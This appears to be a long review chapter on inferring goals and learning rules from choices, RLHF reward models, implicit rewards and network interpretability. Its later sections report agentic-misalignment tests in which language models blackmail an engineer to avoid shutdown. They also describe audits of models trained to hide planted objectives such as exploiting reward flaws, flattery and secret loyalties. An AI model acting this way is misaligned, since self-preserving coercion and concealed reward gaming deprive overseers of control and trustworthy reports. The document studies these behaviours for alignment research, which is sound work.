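Researchers use *parameter recovery* to check whether a fit can be trusted. They simulate choices with known parameters, fit the same model to those choices and compare the estimates with the true values. Sugawara and Katahira found correlations of 0.75 to 0.98 between the two. But a high correlation shows only that the estimates put people in roughly the right order. The estimates can still all be too high or too low. Vidal-Perez and colleagues found that, with the usual assumptions, the hybrid model's estimates were on average 0.29 too low for φ and 0.031 too high for the bias.

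*Model recovery* tests whether researchers can identify the right model. They simulate data from each candidate, fit all the candidates to each dataset and count how often the true model, the one that generated the data, scores best. The result depends on how they score the models, since a model with more parameters can always fit at least as well as a simpler version of itself. Collins used the Akaike information criterion, which subtracts a fixed penalty for each parameter, because with a stricter criterion, a simpler model than the true one had too often scored best.

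The results of both tests depend on what the researchers simulate. The hybrid model passed when Sugawara and Katahira simulated one task with plausible parameters they had chosen, but it failed when Vidal-Perez and colleagues used parameters from real participants in ten experiments. Neither test can show that the true model is missing from the list of candidate models.

A third check can give some warning of that. Researchers simulate choices from the fitted model and see whether they resemble the real ones in ways that the model wasn't directly fitted to match. Collins's reward-learning models reproduced how quickly people improved with different numbers of pictures, and would have looked adequate if she hadn't also compared their mistakes with people's. The check can therefore miss a model's flaws if researchers don't compare the right features of the choices.

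### Learning rules found from data

Researchers can use a flexible model to find the learning rule instead of choosing one from a list. *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making* was an early compromise. It assumed that an animal's decision weights change in the direction that increases expected reward, with random noise added to each step. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) made much weaker assumptions. It used a recurrent network that keeps a few numbers as its memory, updates them after each choice and outcome, and uses them to predict the next choice. Training determines what the numbers represent and how they change.

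Networks with one to four of these numbers predicted the choices of monkeys, rats and mice better than over 30 existing models did. On simulated animals that followed a known rule, they predicted as well as the true model. They needed more data than the older models, however, and overtook them only with 500 to 3,000 choices from one animal. Ji-An and colleagues reduced this to about 350 in one task by training a large network on all the animals, then training a small one to imitate its predictions for a single animal. With this method, small networks also predicted people's choices best in three tasks, with 150 to 200 choices per person.

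Because the networks are small, the researchers could plot how every outcome changes an animal's preference. In one monkey, an unrewarded choice moved the estimate for that option towards the estimate for the other option, rather than towards zero as existing models assume. When the researchers added this effect to an ordinary learning model, the model predicted choices nearly as well as the network. In some tasks, however, the improvement over older models was small.

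*Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) tested which assumption limited the accuracy of older models. Its 862 participants chose repeatedly among four options whose payouts drifted over time. The best conventional model predicted 60.6% of new people's choices, and a recurrent network predicted 68.3%. Eckstein and colleagues then let a neural network learn the formulas for updating values and for repetition, but kept the conventional model's structure, with one value and one repetition score per option. This hybrid predicted only 60.8%, and its learned formula for values was close to the standard one. People therefore seem to use a richer memory of past events than one running estimate per option can hold. However, LaFollette (2025), in *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning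 in humans*, found a rule with a different shape, so the standard formula may not be the best in every task.

Other researchers have searched for learning rules written as short computer programs. Castro and colleagues used a language model to write and revise such programs, but the programs predicted choices less accurately than neural networks. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) closed most of that gap. Its system first evolves programs to predict as well as possible, then simplifies them while keeping a minimum level of accuracy. A program's score is the typical probability it gave to the subject's actual choice. The best programs scored higher than handcrafted models by 5.8 percentage points for people, and by 0.5 to 1.4 points for flies, monkeys and rats. Even the simplest programs usually predicted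 better than the handcrafted models, and they were simpler on average.

The programs for people contained an unexpected rule. The latest reward completely replaces the old value of the chosen option, while the values of the other options drift towards the recent average reward. This implies that a high reward on the last choice makes a person more likely to repeat it, but high rewards before that make her more likely to switch, because they have raised the values of the alternatives. Kasenberg and colleagues found this pattern in the original data. In the standard model, by contrast, earlier rewards from an option would make her more likely to stay with it.

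### What the participants value

As models have predicted choices better, researchers have changed their views about how people learn much more than their views about what people want. Most of these studies give every model the reward as an input, so they could reveal little about what people want. The networks also don't separate liking an option from a habit of choosing it, since they only have to predict the choice. Shah and colleagues found with simulated agents that the model that predicts best may recover almost nothing of the goal.

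The conclusions about preferences do change when the researchers haven't fixed the value of an outcome in advance. *Choice perseverance underlies pursuing a hard-to-get target in an avatar choice task* describes an experiment in which participants chose between avatars that reacted to them positively or negatively. The researchers compared unequal learning rates with a choice trace as explanations, and concluded that participants who kept pursuing a hard-to-get avatar were repeating earlier choices. On that account, their persistence isn't evidence that they found the avatar more attractive because it was hard to get.

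Kasenberg and colleagues found a similar case in monkeys that chose among three pictures, one of which the experimenters occasionally replaced with a new one. The monkeys tended to try the new picture. Earlier models explained this by giving the new picture a high starting value, as if the monkey expected a large reward, and then updating that value at the same rate as any other. These models underestimated how often monkeys chose a picture when it first appeared. Most of the discovered programs instead keep a separate record of how new each picture is, which fades independently of the rewards. The earlier models imply that the monkey is optimistic about new pictures and wants only the reward, whereas the programs imply that novelty itself attracts it. The programs predict the choices better, but Kasenberg and colleagues regard them as hypotheses and suggest looking in the brain for separate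 signals of novelty and expected reward.

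## Reward models and fine-tuned language models

Developers of language models have to infer what people value in an answer. They ask people which of two answers is better and train a *reward model*, a neural network that scores answers, to predict those choices. Then they train the language model to earn high scores. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An observer can try to infer a goal from the comparisons, the finished language model or the data that shaped it. Each inference needs its own assumption about how a goal is connected to behaviour.

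### From comparisons to a reward

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

where r(y) is the reward of answer y. This is Boltzmann choice between two options with β = 1. If one answer is worth 1 more than the other, raters pick it 73% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Adding the same amount to both rewards makes no difference, so comparisons reveal only the gap between them.

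The formula leaves open what r stands for when people compare longer stretches of behaviour, such as two clips of a delivery van driving through a grid. Most researchers take it to be the *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. They replace r with minus the clip's regret, which they define as

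regret = Σ_t [ V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t) ]

V\*(s) is the value of the best action in state s, so this kind of regret compares each action with the best one available in that state. The no-regret learners were compared with the best single action for the whole period, which is an easier standard to meet.

Suppose a van receives a reward of −1 for each step and the task ends when it reaches its destination. Two clips start five squares from the destination and last two steps. The van drives towards the destination in the first clip and away from it in the second. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so a rater who judges by partial return is equally likely to pick either. Each step away uses one step and adds another to the remaining journey, so the second clip has a regret of 4, while the first has none. A rater who judges by regret picks the first clip 98% of the time.

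An observer who wrongly assumes partial return has to explain that 98% with rewards inside the clips. He might conclude that a step towards the destination is worth 0 and a step away is worth −2. These numbers are the steps' *optimal advantages*, meaning how much worse each step is than the best one. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies what happens when an observer treats them as rewards. Here they would still send the van to its destination. But the two clips are equally long, so adding any constant to the reward for each step would fit the comparisons just as well. If the constant were large enough, the van would do best by never arriving, as in the maze where every step earned a positive reward.

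Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons based on partial return never reveal this constant. Comparisons based on regret do, because the constant affects which steps are mistakes. In their grids, where the length of a task can vary, the partial-return method failed badly until they added a workaround.

The two models also differ when outcomes depend on chance. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 0, and a gamble has equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. A rater who judges by partial return and never errs prefers winning to the safe action and the safe action to losing, whether the win is 9 or 11. The gamble is better than the safe action only if the win is 11, so her comparisons don't reveal the best action. (If she made occasional mistakes, their frequency would reveal the size of the win.) A rater who judges by regret prefers the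 gamble when the win is 11, even in a clip where it lost. Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge by regret, unlimited comparisons identify the best policies.

To test whether a regret model or a partial-return model better describes people's preferences, Knox and colleagues taught people the rules of a delivery game, with the rewards expressed in dollars, and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. The regret model gave a typical probability of 57% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 54% for the partial-return model and 50% for guessing. Regret described people better, but neither model described them well. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models led to near-optimal driving, while with smaller samples the regret model did so more often. The partial-return model's results also depended on a second batch of comparisons, which Knox and colleagues had collected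 only to improve them. Without that batch, the model did worse than driving at random.

When people compare single answers from a language model, the reward and regret models of preference agree. Both answers start from the same prompt and the task ends when the answer does, so the answer with the higher reward also has the lower regret. The models can differ when people compare long sequences of actions by an AI agent, because a rater may prefer an agent that worked sensibly and failed to one that took a reckless shortcut and succeeded.

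### Raters who change

Rather than fitting a preference model to raters, a developer can influence raters to choose as the model assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tests three ways to do this. The first, showing raters the partial return or regret of each clip, brought their choices close to the chosen model, but it is possible only if the researchers already know the rewards. The second, teaching raters to apply one of the models, worked about as well. In a follow-up, however, raters who had to apply this training to a new task no longer followed one of the models at all, perhaps because the procedure had tired them. The third, changing only the wording of the question, had a significant effect for some models and settings but not others.

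These interventions did not change the rewards, so people with the same goal can give different comparisons depending on how they were trained and what they were asked. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite evidence that raters often change their answers when they believe the answers will train an AI, sometimes going against their own judgement to teach it a norm.

Raters may also get better at the task as they do it. Suppose a rater values an accurate answer at 2 and a fluent one at 1. She can recognise fluency immediately but only gradually learns to check facts. When she compares an accurate but clumsy answer with a fluent but wrong one, she chooses the accurate answer 27% of the time at first, because she notices only the fluency. Once she can check facts, she chooses it 73% of the time. If half of her comparisons come from each stage, the average is 50%, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted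 to them assigns equal value to accuracy and fluency. If three-quarters come from the first stage, the average is 38%, and the fitted model assigns more value to fluency. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

If the rater is learning, the observer could discard her early comparisons, as Giles and Chan's results suggested for demonstrations. But a rater who checks facts at first and then gets tired of it goes through the same two stages in the opposite order, so the observer should keep her early comparisons. Even a model that allows a rater's apparent priorities to change can't identify which stage shows what she wants. Knox and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in the regret model. It assumes that people can recognise good decisions when they see them, which is less true of people with little expertise.

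### From a fine-tuned model to a reward

An observer who has the original language model and the fine-tuned one, but not the reward that produced the change, can compare the probabilities the two models assign to each response. To infer the reward from those probabilities, he has to assume a training rule.

The usual assumption is that training maximised the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. For a given prompt, let π_ref(y) be the original model's probability of response y and π(y) the new model's. Training then maximises

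Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, define a candidate π\* that multiplies each original probability by an amount that grows with the reward:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log( π\*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

Substituting this for r(y) in the first expression reduces it to

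β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only if π = π\*, so π\* is the best policy. If training reached it, the reward of each response is β log(π/π_ref), called the *implicit reward*, plus a constant that is the same for every response to that prompt.

This would be the formula for inverting Boltzmann choice if the original model had given every response the same probability. With a real language model, a response can have a high implicit reward and still be rare, because the formula measures how much fine-tuning has changed its probability. The constant can differ between prompts, so we can't use the formula to tell whether a good answer to one question is worth more than a good answer to another.

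The implicit reward is proportional to β. Suppose fine-tuning raised the probability of one response from 20% to 50%. Its implicit reward is 0.09 if β = 0.1 and 0.46 if β = 0.5. The combined probability of all the other responses fell from 80% to 50%. If they have equal rewards, the first response's reward is higher than each of theirs by 0.14 if β = 0.1 and by 0.69 if β = 0.5.

A developer might stop training early instead of using a penalty. If each round multiplies the probability of a response by exp(ηr) before rescaling, as exponential weights does, then after t rounds the model matches one trained with a penalty of β = 1/(ηt). An observer who doesn't know how long training lasted can't tell a strong preference from a long training run. This rule still ranks the responses correctly, but another optimiser can distort the ranking as well, as in the example of the machine with two dials.

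### Imitating the best of several answers

Some training rules leave no trace of how much better one response is than another. Suppose the developer draws n responses from the original model, keeps the one with the highest reward, and trains the new model to imitate the responses that survive. Let F be a response's quantile, the share of the original model's responses that score below it. A response survives only if the other n − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability F^(n−1). Any of the n draws could be the survivor, so with many possible responses and no ties, the new probability is n × F^(n−1) times the old one. The log ratio is therefore

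log(π/π_ref) = log n + (n − 1) log F

The reward appears only through F, so only the ranking survives. For n = 4:

| Quantile of the response | Log ratio | Inferred reward if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile | 1.36 | 0.14 |
| 90th percentile | 1.07 | 0.11 |
| 50th percentile | −0.69 | −0.07 |
| 10th percentile | −5.52 | −0.55 |

Responses at the 90th and 50th percentiles differ by 1.76 in log ratio, whether the better one's true reward is higher by 0.01 or by 1,000. The log ratio cannot exceed log n, which is 1.39 here, so a brilliant answer looks barely better than a good one. A slightly poor answer may look terrible if most others are a little better.

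An observer who knows that the developer used this method can calculate F exactly. If he assumes the penalty instead, he may not be able to tell from a single response that he is wrong. For example, if the response that rose from 20% to 50% was the best available, choosing the best of three would have raised it to 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. An observer who assumed the penalty with β = 0.1 would conclude that this response was worth 0.14 more than the others, while one who knew the developer had used best-of-three could conclude only that it was worth more.

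A third possibility is that the developer trained the model to imitate a fixed set of examples, without a reward. The log ratio then measures how much more common a response is in the examples than in the original model's output, so it reflects a preference only if whoever chose the examples had one.

### Tests on new data

Developers also use the implicit reward to train language models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) substitutes it for r in the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the language model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The unknown constant cancels because both answers respond to the same prompt. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes how DPO removes the need for a separate reward model. The fine-tuned language model can then act as its own reward model, and researchers can test its implicit rewards on comparisons it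 wasn't trained on.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that DPO's implicit rewards fitted the training comparisons about as well as a separate reward model did. But the implicit rewards were less accurate on five kinds of unfamiliar data, by 3% on average and up to 7%.

Whether implicit reward models do worse than ordinary ones on unfamiliar data depends on the kind of data. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained six small language models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, as both implicit and ordinary reward models. The two versions used the same comparisons and differed only in how they calculated the reward. The implicit version was usually less accurate when the researchers paraphrased the test answers or translated them into another language,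 but it did as well or better when they switched to mathematics or computer code.

Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to implicit rewards' greater dependence on exact wording. An ordinary reward model calculates its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, and answers with similar meanings often have similar representations. An implicit reward depends on the probability of each word or part of a word, so training that raises it for one answer may not change it for a differently worded answer with the same meaning, or may even lower it. If fine-tuning has made a model more likely to write "I can't help with that" but not "I won't do this", an observer who takes the log ratios literally will conclude that the model values a particular phrase, even though its developers were rewarding refusals.

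Razin and colleagues proved that a model's probabilities can recognise good answers before the model learns to produce them, which contradicts a different explanation other researchers had suggested. The model's total probability of answering correctly has to grow by at most a factor of exp(δ/β) to give every correct answer an implicit reward at least δ above every wrong one. With δ and β both at 0.1, that factor is 2.7. A model that answers correctly once in a million attempts could therefore tell correct answers from wrong ones perfectly and still answer correctly fewer than three times in a million.

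They confirmed this with a puzzle in which a path must visit every point of a network once and return to its start. The implicit reward model distinguished correct paths from incorrect ones in 99.3% of new cases, compared with 98.0% for the ordinary reward model. But it never produced a correct path itself, so an observer who only sampled its answers would find no sign of the preference in its probabilities.

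These experiments tested reward inference from a fine-tuned model under favourable conditions. The researchers knew β and the training rule, and they scored only which of two answers ranked higher, not by how much. An observer studying someone else's model would also have to guess the rule, and most commercial models are trained in several stages under different rules.

### From training data to a goal

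Even with the training data, an observer who skips these calculations and reads the goal from the examples risks getting it wrong, as tests of *agentic misalignment* show. In these tests, a language model acts as an agent in a fictional scenario where it can pursue its assigned goal or avoid being shut down by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's models from doing this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests.

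The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant in similar dilemmas, keeping only those where it resisted the temptation. The rate at which the model gave in fell only to 15%. They then generated new examples with extra instructions to consider honesty, transparency, the limits of the assistant's own knowledge and the like, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant resisted in all of these examples too, but more often explained why in terms of its values. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%.

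An observer who recorded only the assistant's actions would see the same choice in both sets of examples and infer the same goal from them. That choice fits both a model that respects human oversight everywhere and a model that avoids blackmail in scenes of this type. The difference between the two models appears only when the situation changes, as it did with the two people who valued lever A equally until somebody restocked it.

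Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases like the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model, had received this kind of training. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training examples, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that never had this training.

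Another dataset worked better although it looked much less like the test. In its conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Just 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations matched the result of about 85 million tokens of test-like examples with reasons, and the resulting model also did best on the broader audit. The quality of the reasoning seems to have been essential. In the full procedure, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers skipped this final rewrite, the misbehaviour rate rose from about 1% to 19%.

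The text before an answer also affects what a model learns from that answer. Kutasov and colleagues report that training examples of good behaviour had a stronger effect when the behaviour followed an instruction to pursue a goal by any means. This makes sense if training changes a model most when an example differs from what the model would have done. An observer therefore needs to know the original model as well as the examples, just as they need π_ref to calculate an implicit reward.

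Kutasov and colleagues think the misbehaviour came from a gap in the earlier safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tool use. They suggest that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on expectations about AI from its original training text, including science fiction. As evidence, they report that the model misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though none of these texts were about blackmail. But models trained this way still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. If a model's values depend on which character it takes itself to be, a single reward function may not describe them.

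The reward model from the researchers' RLHF training had the same gap. When they used it to select which test-like examples to keep, the result was even worse than the 15% they got by checking only that the assistant had resisted. They believe the model didn't have a good sense of proper behaviour in such situations. Its scores summarised people's preferences well enough in ordinary chats but were a poor guide to what people would want from an agent.

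None of this measures a goal directly. Lower rates of blackmail could reflect different values or a better grasp of what was being tested, although the improvement in separate audits makes the second explanation less likely. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't fully explain why some of their methods work, and their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

Researchers still disagree, even within Anthropic, about whether alignment training usually generalises. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten known problems, including deception,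 flattery and giving in to users who try to get around the safety rules. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits lasting several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

The two findings can both be true. Chen and colleagues picked problems that existing benchmarks already measure and checked whether the improvement carried over to other tests and models, but a developer who wants to give a model a certain character is trying to shape its behaviour in situations nobody has listed. Anthropic also notes that the audits are only a proxy for real misbehaviour, and that the study didn't test whether the gains last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks. Kutasov and colleagues did find that the effects of their constitution documents survived further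 reinforcement learning, but that training was also meant to make the model harmless, so it pushed in the same direction.

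## What a network's internals add

Tests like those of Kutasov and colleagues measure what a model does. Researchers can also record and change a neural network's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, while it runs. They can restart the network and give it a different history, which nobody can do with a person. An observer with this much access might hope to read the learning rule, or the goal itself, from the network instead of making assumptions about it.

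### Information that a network holds but doesn't use

To find out whether a network holds some quantity, researchers usually train a *probe*, a small model that predicts the quantity from the activations. If the probe is accurate on new cases, the quantity is *decodable*, but the network may not use it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists decoding a concept and then reporting that the network computes it among four common failures in the field. A better test is to change the activations and see whether the output changes as expected.

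*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that information can be easy to decode from a model's activations yet have little effect on its output. The researchers gave language models sequences of symbols from a simulated system whose hidden state changed at random and affected which symbol came next. They had built the system, so they knew the best possible prediction at each point. One candidate for the models' method was to predict from the latest symbol alone. A probe could easily decode this prediction from the activations of Qwen-3-1.7B, even in a setting where a good predictor has to combine evidence from many symbols. But when the researchers replaced it in the activations with the prediction from another sequence, the output hardly changed. In a setting where the latest symbol is almost enough to identify the state, the same replacement steered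 the output about as well as replacing the correct beliefs about the state did.

Interventions also need assumptions. To test whether a network follows some algorithm, researchers match the steps of the algorithm to parts of the activations, swap those parts between two inputs, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that if the matching can be complicated enough, the check succeeds over 80% of the time in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several different algorithms can pass such tests on the same network. An observer therefore has to decide in advance which kinds of matching to allow. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer similarly had to decide which planners to allow, because an unrestricted planner can turn any reward function into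 any policy.

### Prediction errors in language models

*In-context learning* is a language model's ability to get better at a task as its prompt supplies more examples, even though its weights stay fixed. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for the learning rule behind this ability. They told Llama 3 70B to maximize its reward in a game where each round had two left-or-right choices, with a reward only after the second. A Q-learner described Llama's choices better than a learner that used only immediate rewards. The Q-learner gave a typical choice a probability only 2 or 3% higher than the other learner did, but the evidence over all the choices was strong.

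Demircan and colleagues then trained *sparse autoencoders*, networks that re-express activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. One feature, in the 34th of Llama's 80 blocks, correlated at 0.58 with the Q-learner's prediction errors. When they switched it off, Llama earned less and behaved less like a Q-learner. Switching off the feature least related to prediction errors did not make Llama behave less like a Q-learner. The intervention is better evidence than the correlation, because the researchers had picked the best match from a great many features.

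A correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation, and a rival rule could produce a similar signal, since someone who updates by Bayes' rule is also surprised by an unexpected reward. Demircan and colleagues tested one rival directly, in a task without rewards. They gave Llama a list of 401 places visited on a random walk through a network of linked places, and it predicted the next one. A learner could do this by counting how often each place follows each of the others, or by using prediction errors to learn which places tend to come up later. The prediction errors had a correlation of up to 0.60 with a feature in Llama, while the counting learner's surprise reached only 0.18. Switching off the best-matching feature cut Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

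In the reward tasks, the researchers knew the goal because they had written the rewards into the prompt. An observer who didn't know it would have to calculate the prediction errors for every candidate goal and see which fitted best. At the lever machine, reversing someone's tastes reverses the sign of all her prediction errors, so a feature that signals good surprises under one goal signals bad surprises under the other.

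*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) reports "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons" in models that solve mathematics problems. A probe that read fewer than 1% of a layer's activations could estimate whether the model would answer correctly. Setting the most important 1% to zero in a single layer of one model cut its accuracy from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. The model could still recall facts about as well as before, and setting a random 1% to zero instead made almost no difference to its accuracy.

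The names suggest more than the evidence supports. Xu and colleagues calculated the prediction errors themselves by having the model finish each partial solution many times and counting a correct answer as a reward of 1. An estimate of its chances would be just as useful to a model whose goal was to fail. Much of the estimate may also reflect how hard a question looks. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the value neurons predicted success with an average score of 0.67, and the length of the question alone scored 0.62. Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary, partly because the neurons they switched off may have unusually large activations, and switching off such neurons might damage the model for other reasons.

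They also used the dopamine neurons to choose the best of four possible next paragraphs at each stage of a solution. Average accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random and 63.5% for choosing by an approximation to the implicit reward.

### Is in-context learning gradient descent?

*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposed a specific learning rule. Suppose a prompt gives N examples of an input x_i and an output y_i, followed by a new input x. A linear model that starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step of size η, to reduce its squared error on the examples, ends up with the weights

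W = (η/N) × Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ

Its prediction for the new input is therefore

Wx = (η/N) × Σ_i y_i (x_i · x)

This is a sum of the example outputs, each weighted by how closely its input matches the new one. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use *attention* layers to combine information from different parts of a prompt. A simplified attention layer computes this kind of sum, so a single layer can carry out a step of gradient descent without changing the network's own weights.

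Training does not necessarily produce such a layer. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) found that the error of a simplified one-layer network fell during training to the error of one gradient step. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proved that training leads to one gradient step if the data meet a certain condition, and that otherwise the network generally learns something other than plain gradient descent.

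Equal errors are weak evidence of equal algorithms. With one input and one weight, a single gradient step from zero gives

w = η × average(xy)

while the weight that fits the examples best is

w = average(xy) / average(x²)

If η = 1 and the average of x² is 1, the gradient step and the best fit are identical. If the true weight is 2 and the inputs are spread out until the average of x² is 4, the gradient step gives 8, while the best fit is still 2. An observer who never changes the spread of the inputs can't tell which rule the network follows.

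Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, tested transformers on inputs that vary far more in some directions than in others, which helps tell learning rules apart. Gradient descent does poorly on such data, but the transformers did not. Their predictions after successive layers matched those of a version of Newton's method, with each middle layer equivalent to about three steps. The difference between the two methods would matter to an observer who infers goals from a learner's updates, because a Newton step can hide how much the learner cares about a goal.

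In 2026, it was still an open question whether trained transformers use gradient descent to learn in context. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer that calculates the best fit directly, and says that the experimental evidence for gradient descent in trained networks remains unclear. A follow-up from November, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), describes a small trained transformer that was about as accurate as four steps of gradient descent, though it seems too simple to carry out four steps.

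All of those networks were trained or built for regression. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that a network's ability to simulate gradient descent doesn't show that an ordinary language model does so. The proposed construction needs more than 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero, and LLaMA-7B has far fewer zeros. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples also gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA-7B's predictions changed when Shen and colleagues reordered eight examples. That argument excludes only the batch version, since order also affects a learner that updates after each example. But they also found that training LLaMA-7B on the examples by gradient descent changed its predictions differently from putting them in the prompt.

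Work by Dai and colleagues may explain part of the disagreement. They compared 12 language models with known prediction methods in 75 settings, and no method matched the models in all of them. When they intervened on Qwen's activations, the most effective quantity came from a predictor that uses a fixed number of recent symbols and learns its weights by something like gradient descent. If the internal method changes with the task, an observer who identifies it on regression problems can't assume that the model uses the same method when learning to earn rewards.

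### Changing the order of events

An observer can also test a learning rule by restarting the network and showing it the same events in a different order. Suppose someone who likes apples pulls lever A twice and gets one apple and one banana. If she updates by Bayes' rule and assumes the odds are fixed, the order doesn't affect her final beliefs. If she moves her estimate halfway to each outcome, an apple followed by a banana takes it from 0 to 0.5 and then to −0.25, while a banana followed by an apple leaves it at 0.25. With β = 2 and lever B still at zero, she pulls A again with probability 0.38 in the first case and 0.62 in the second.

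In October 2026, Chen, Du and colleagues (*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*) ran tests of this kind on transformers that learn which lever is best from a record of pulls and payouts. In theory, such a transformer behaves like the sampler described earlier, who acts on a random draw from her beliefs, if it has unlimited training data and a large enough network. The trained transformers' decisions closely tracked the sampler's, but they failed the test because they gave different answers to records that should have led the sampler to the same beliefs. They failed even when Chen and colleagues forced the networks to ignore the order of the pulls.

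A Bayesian learner who thinks the odds might be drifting would also care about the order of outcomes, so Chen and colleagues added a second test. A consistent Bayesian can't expect to change her mind in a particular direction. If she imagines all the ways the next few pulls might go and averages her future choice probabilities over them, the average should match her present probabilities. Chen and colleagues gave two versions of the network the ability to predict payouts as well as actions, and both failed this test too.

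These tests use no probes and don't require knowing the network's true learning rule, but they can only exclude a rule. The transformers' decisions were so close to the sampler's that the sampler might still be a good enough approximation for inferring a goal. Chen and colleagues did not test this.

### Plans in a game-playing network

Evidence about what a network is going to do bears more directly on its goal. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A careless push can make the level impossible. The agent learned by reinforcement learning and had no built-in model of the game.

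The researchers guessed that the agent might track two things for each square: the direction in which it would next enter the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Probes with only 160 adjustable numbers decoded both from the agent's activations, far more accurately than similar probes predicted them from the board. Together, the decoded directions formed routes from boxes to targets. Some routes changed when a first attempt turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before acting, the decoded plans became better predictions of what it later did.

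To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the agent took the short route. They then added the probes' own directions to its activations, so as to mark the short route as unused and the first step of the long one as planned:

| What the researchers redirected | Took the long route | With random directions instead |
|---|---|---|
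| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. The researchers knew what caused the detours because they had changed the plan themselves. Someone who saw only the detours might conclude that the agent preferred longer routes.

Knowing an agent's plan doesn't settle what its goal is. An agent that wants boxes on targets would plan the same pushes as one that wants the level to be over. Bush and colleagues knew what the agent had been rewarded for and chose concepts that suited that reward. The plan is also poor evidence of the learning rule, since an agent trained to imitate a good player might well plan its route in advance too. But it is evidence against the indifferent planner, at least the version with a fixed habit for every position, because the agent revises its routes and its plans improve when it has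 more time to think.

### Audits for hidden objectives

Audits test whether investigators can discover a disposition that other people have planted in a model. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward systems and to conceal that it did so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that audited the model found the hidden objective. Four teams are too few to show how much each tool contributes, so Sheshadri and colleagues automated the investigation. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation, each in four versions of a language model. They then trained all 56 models not to disclose the planted behaviour.

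The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour.

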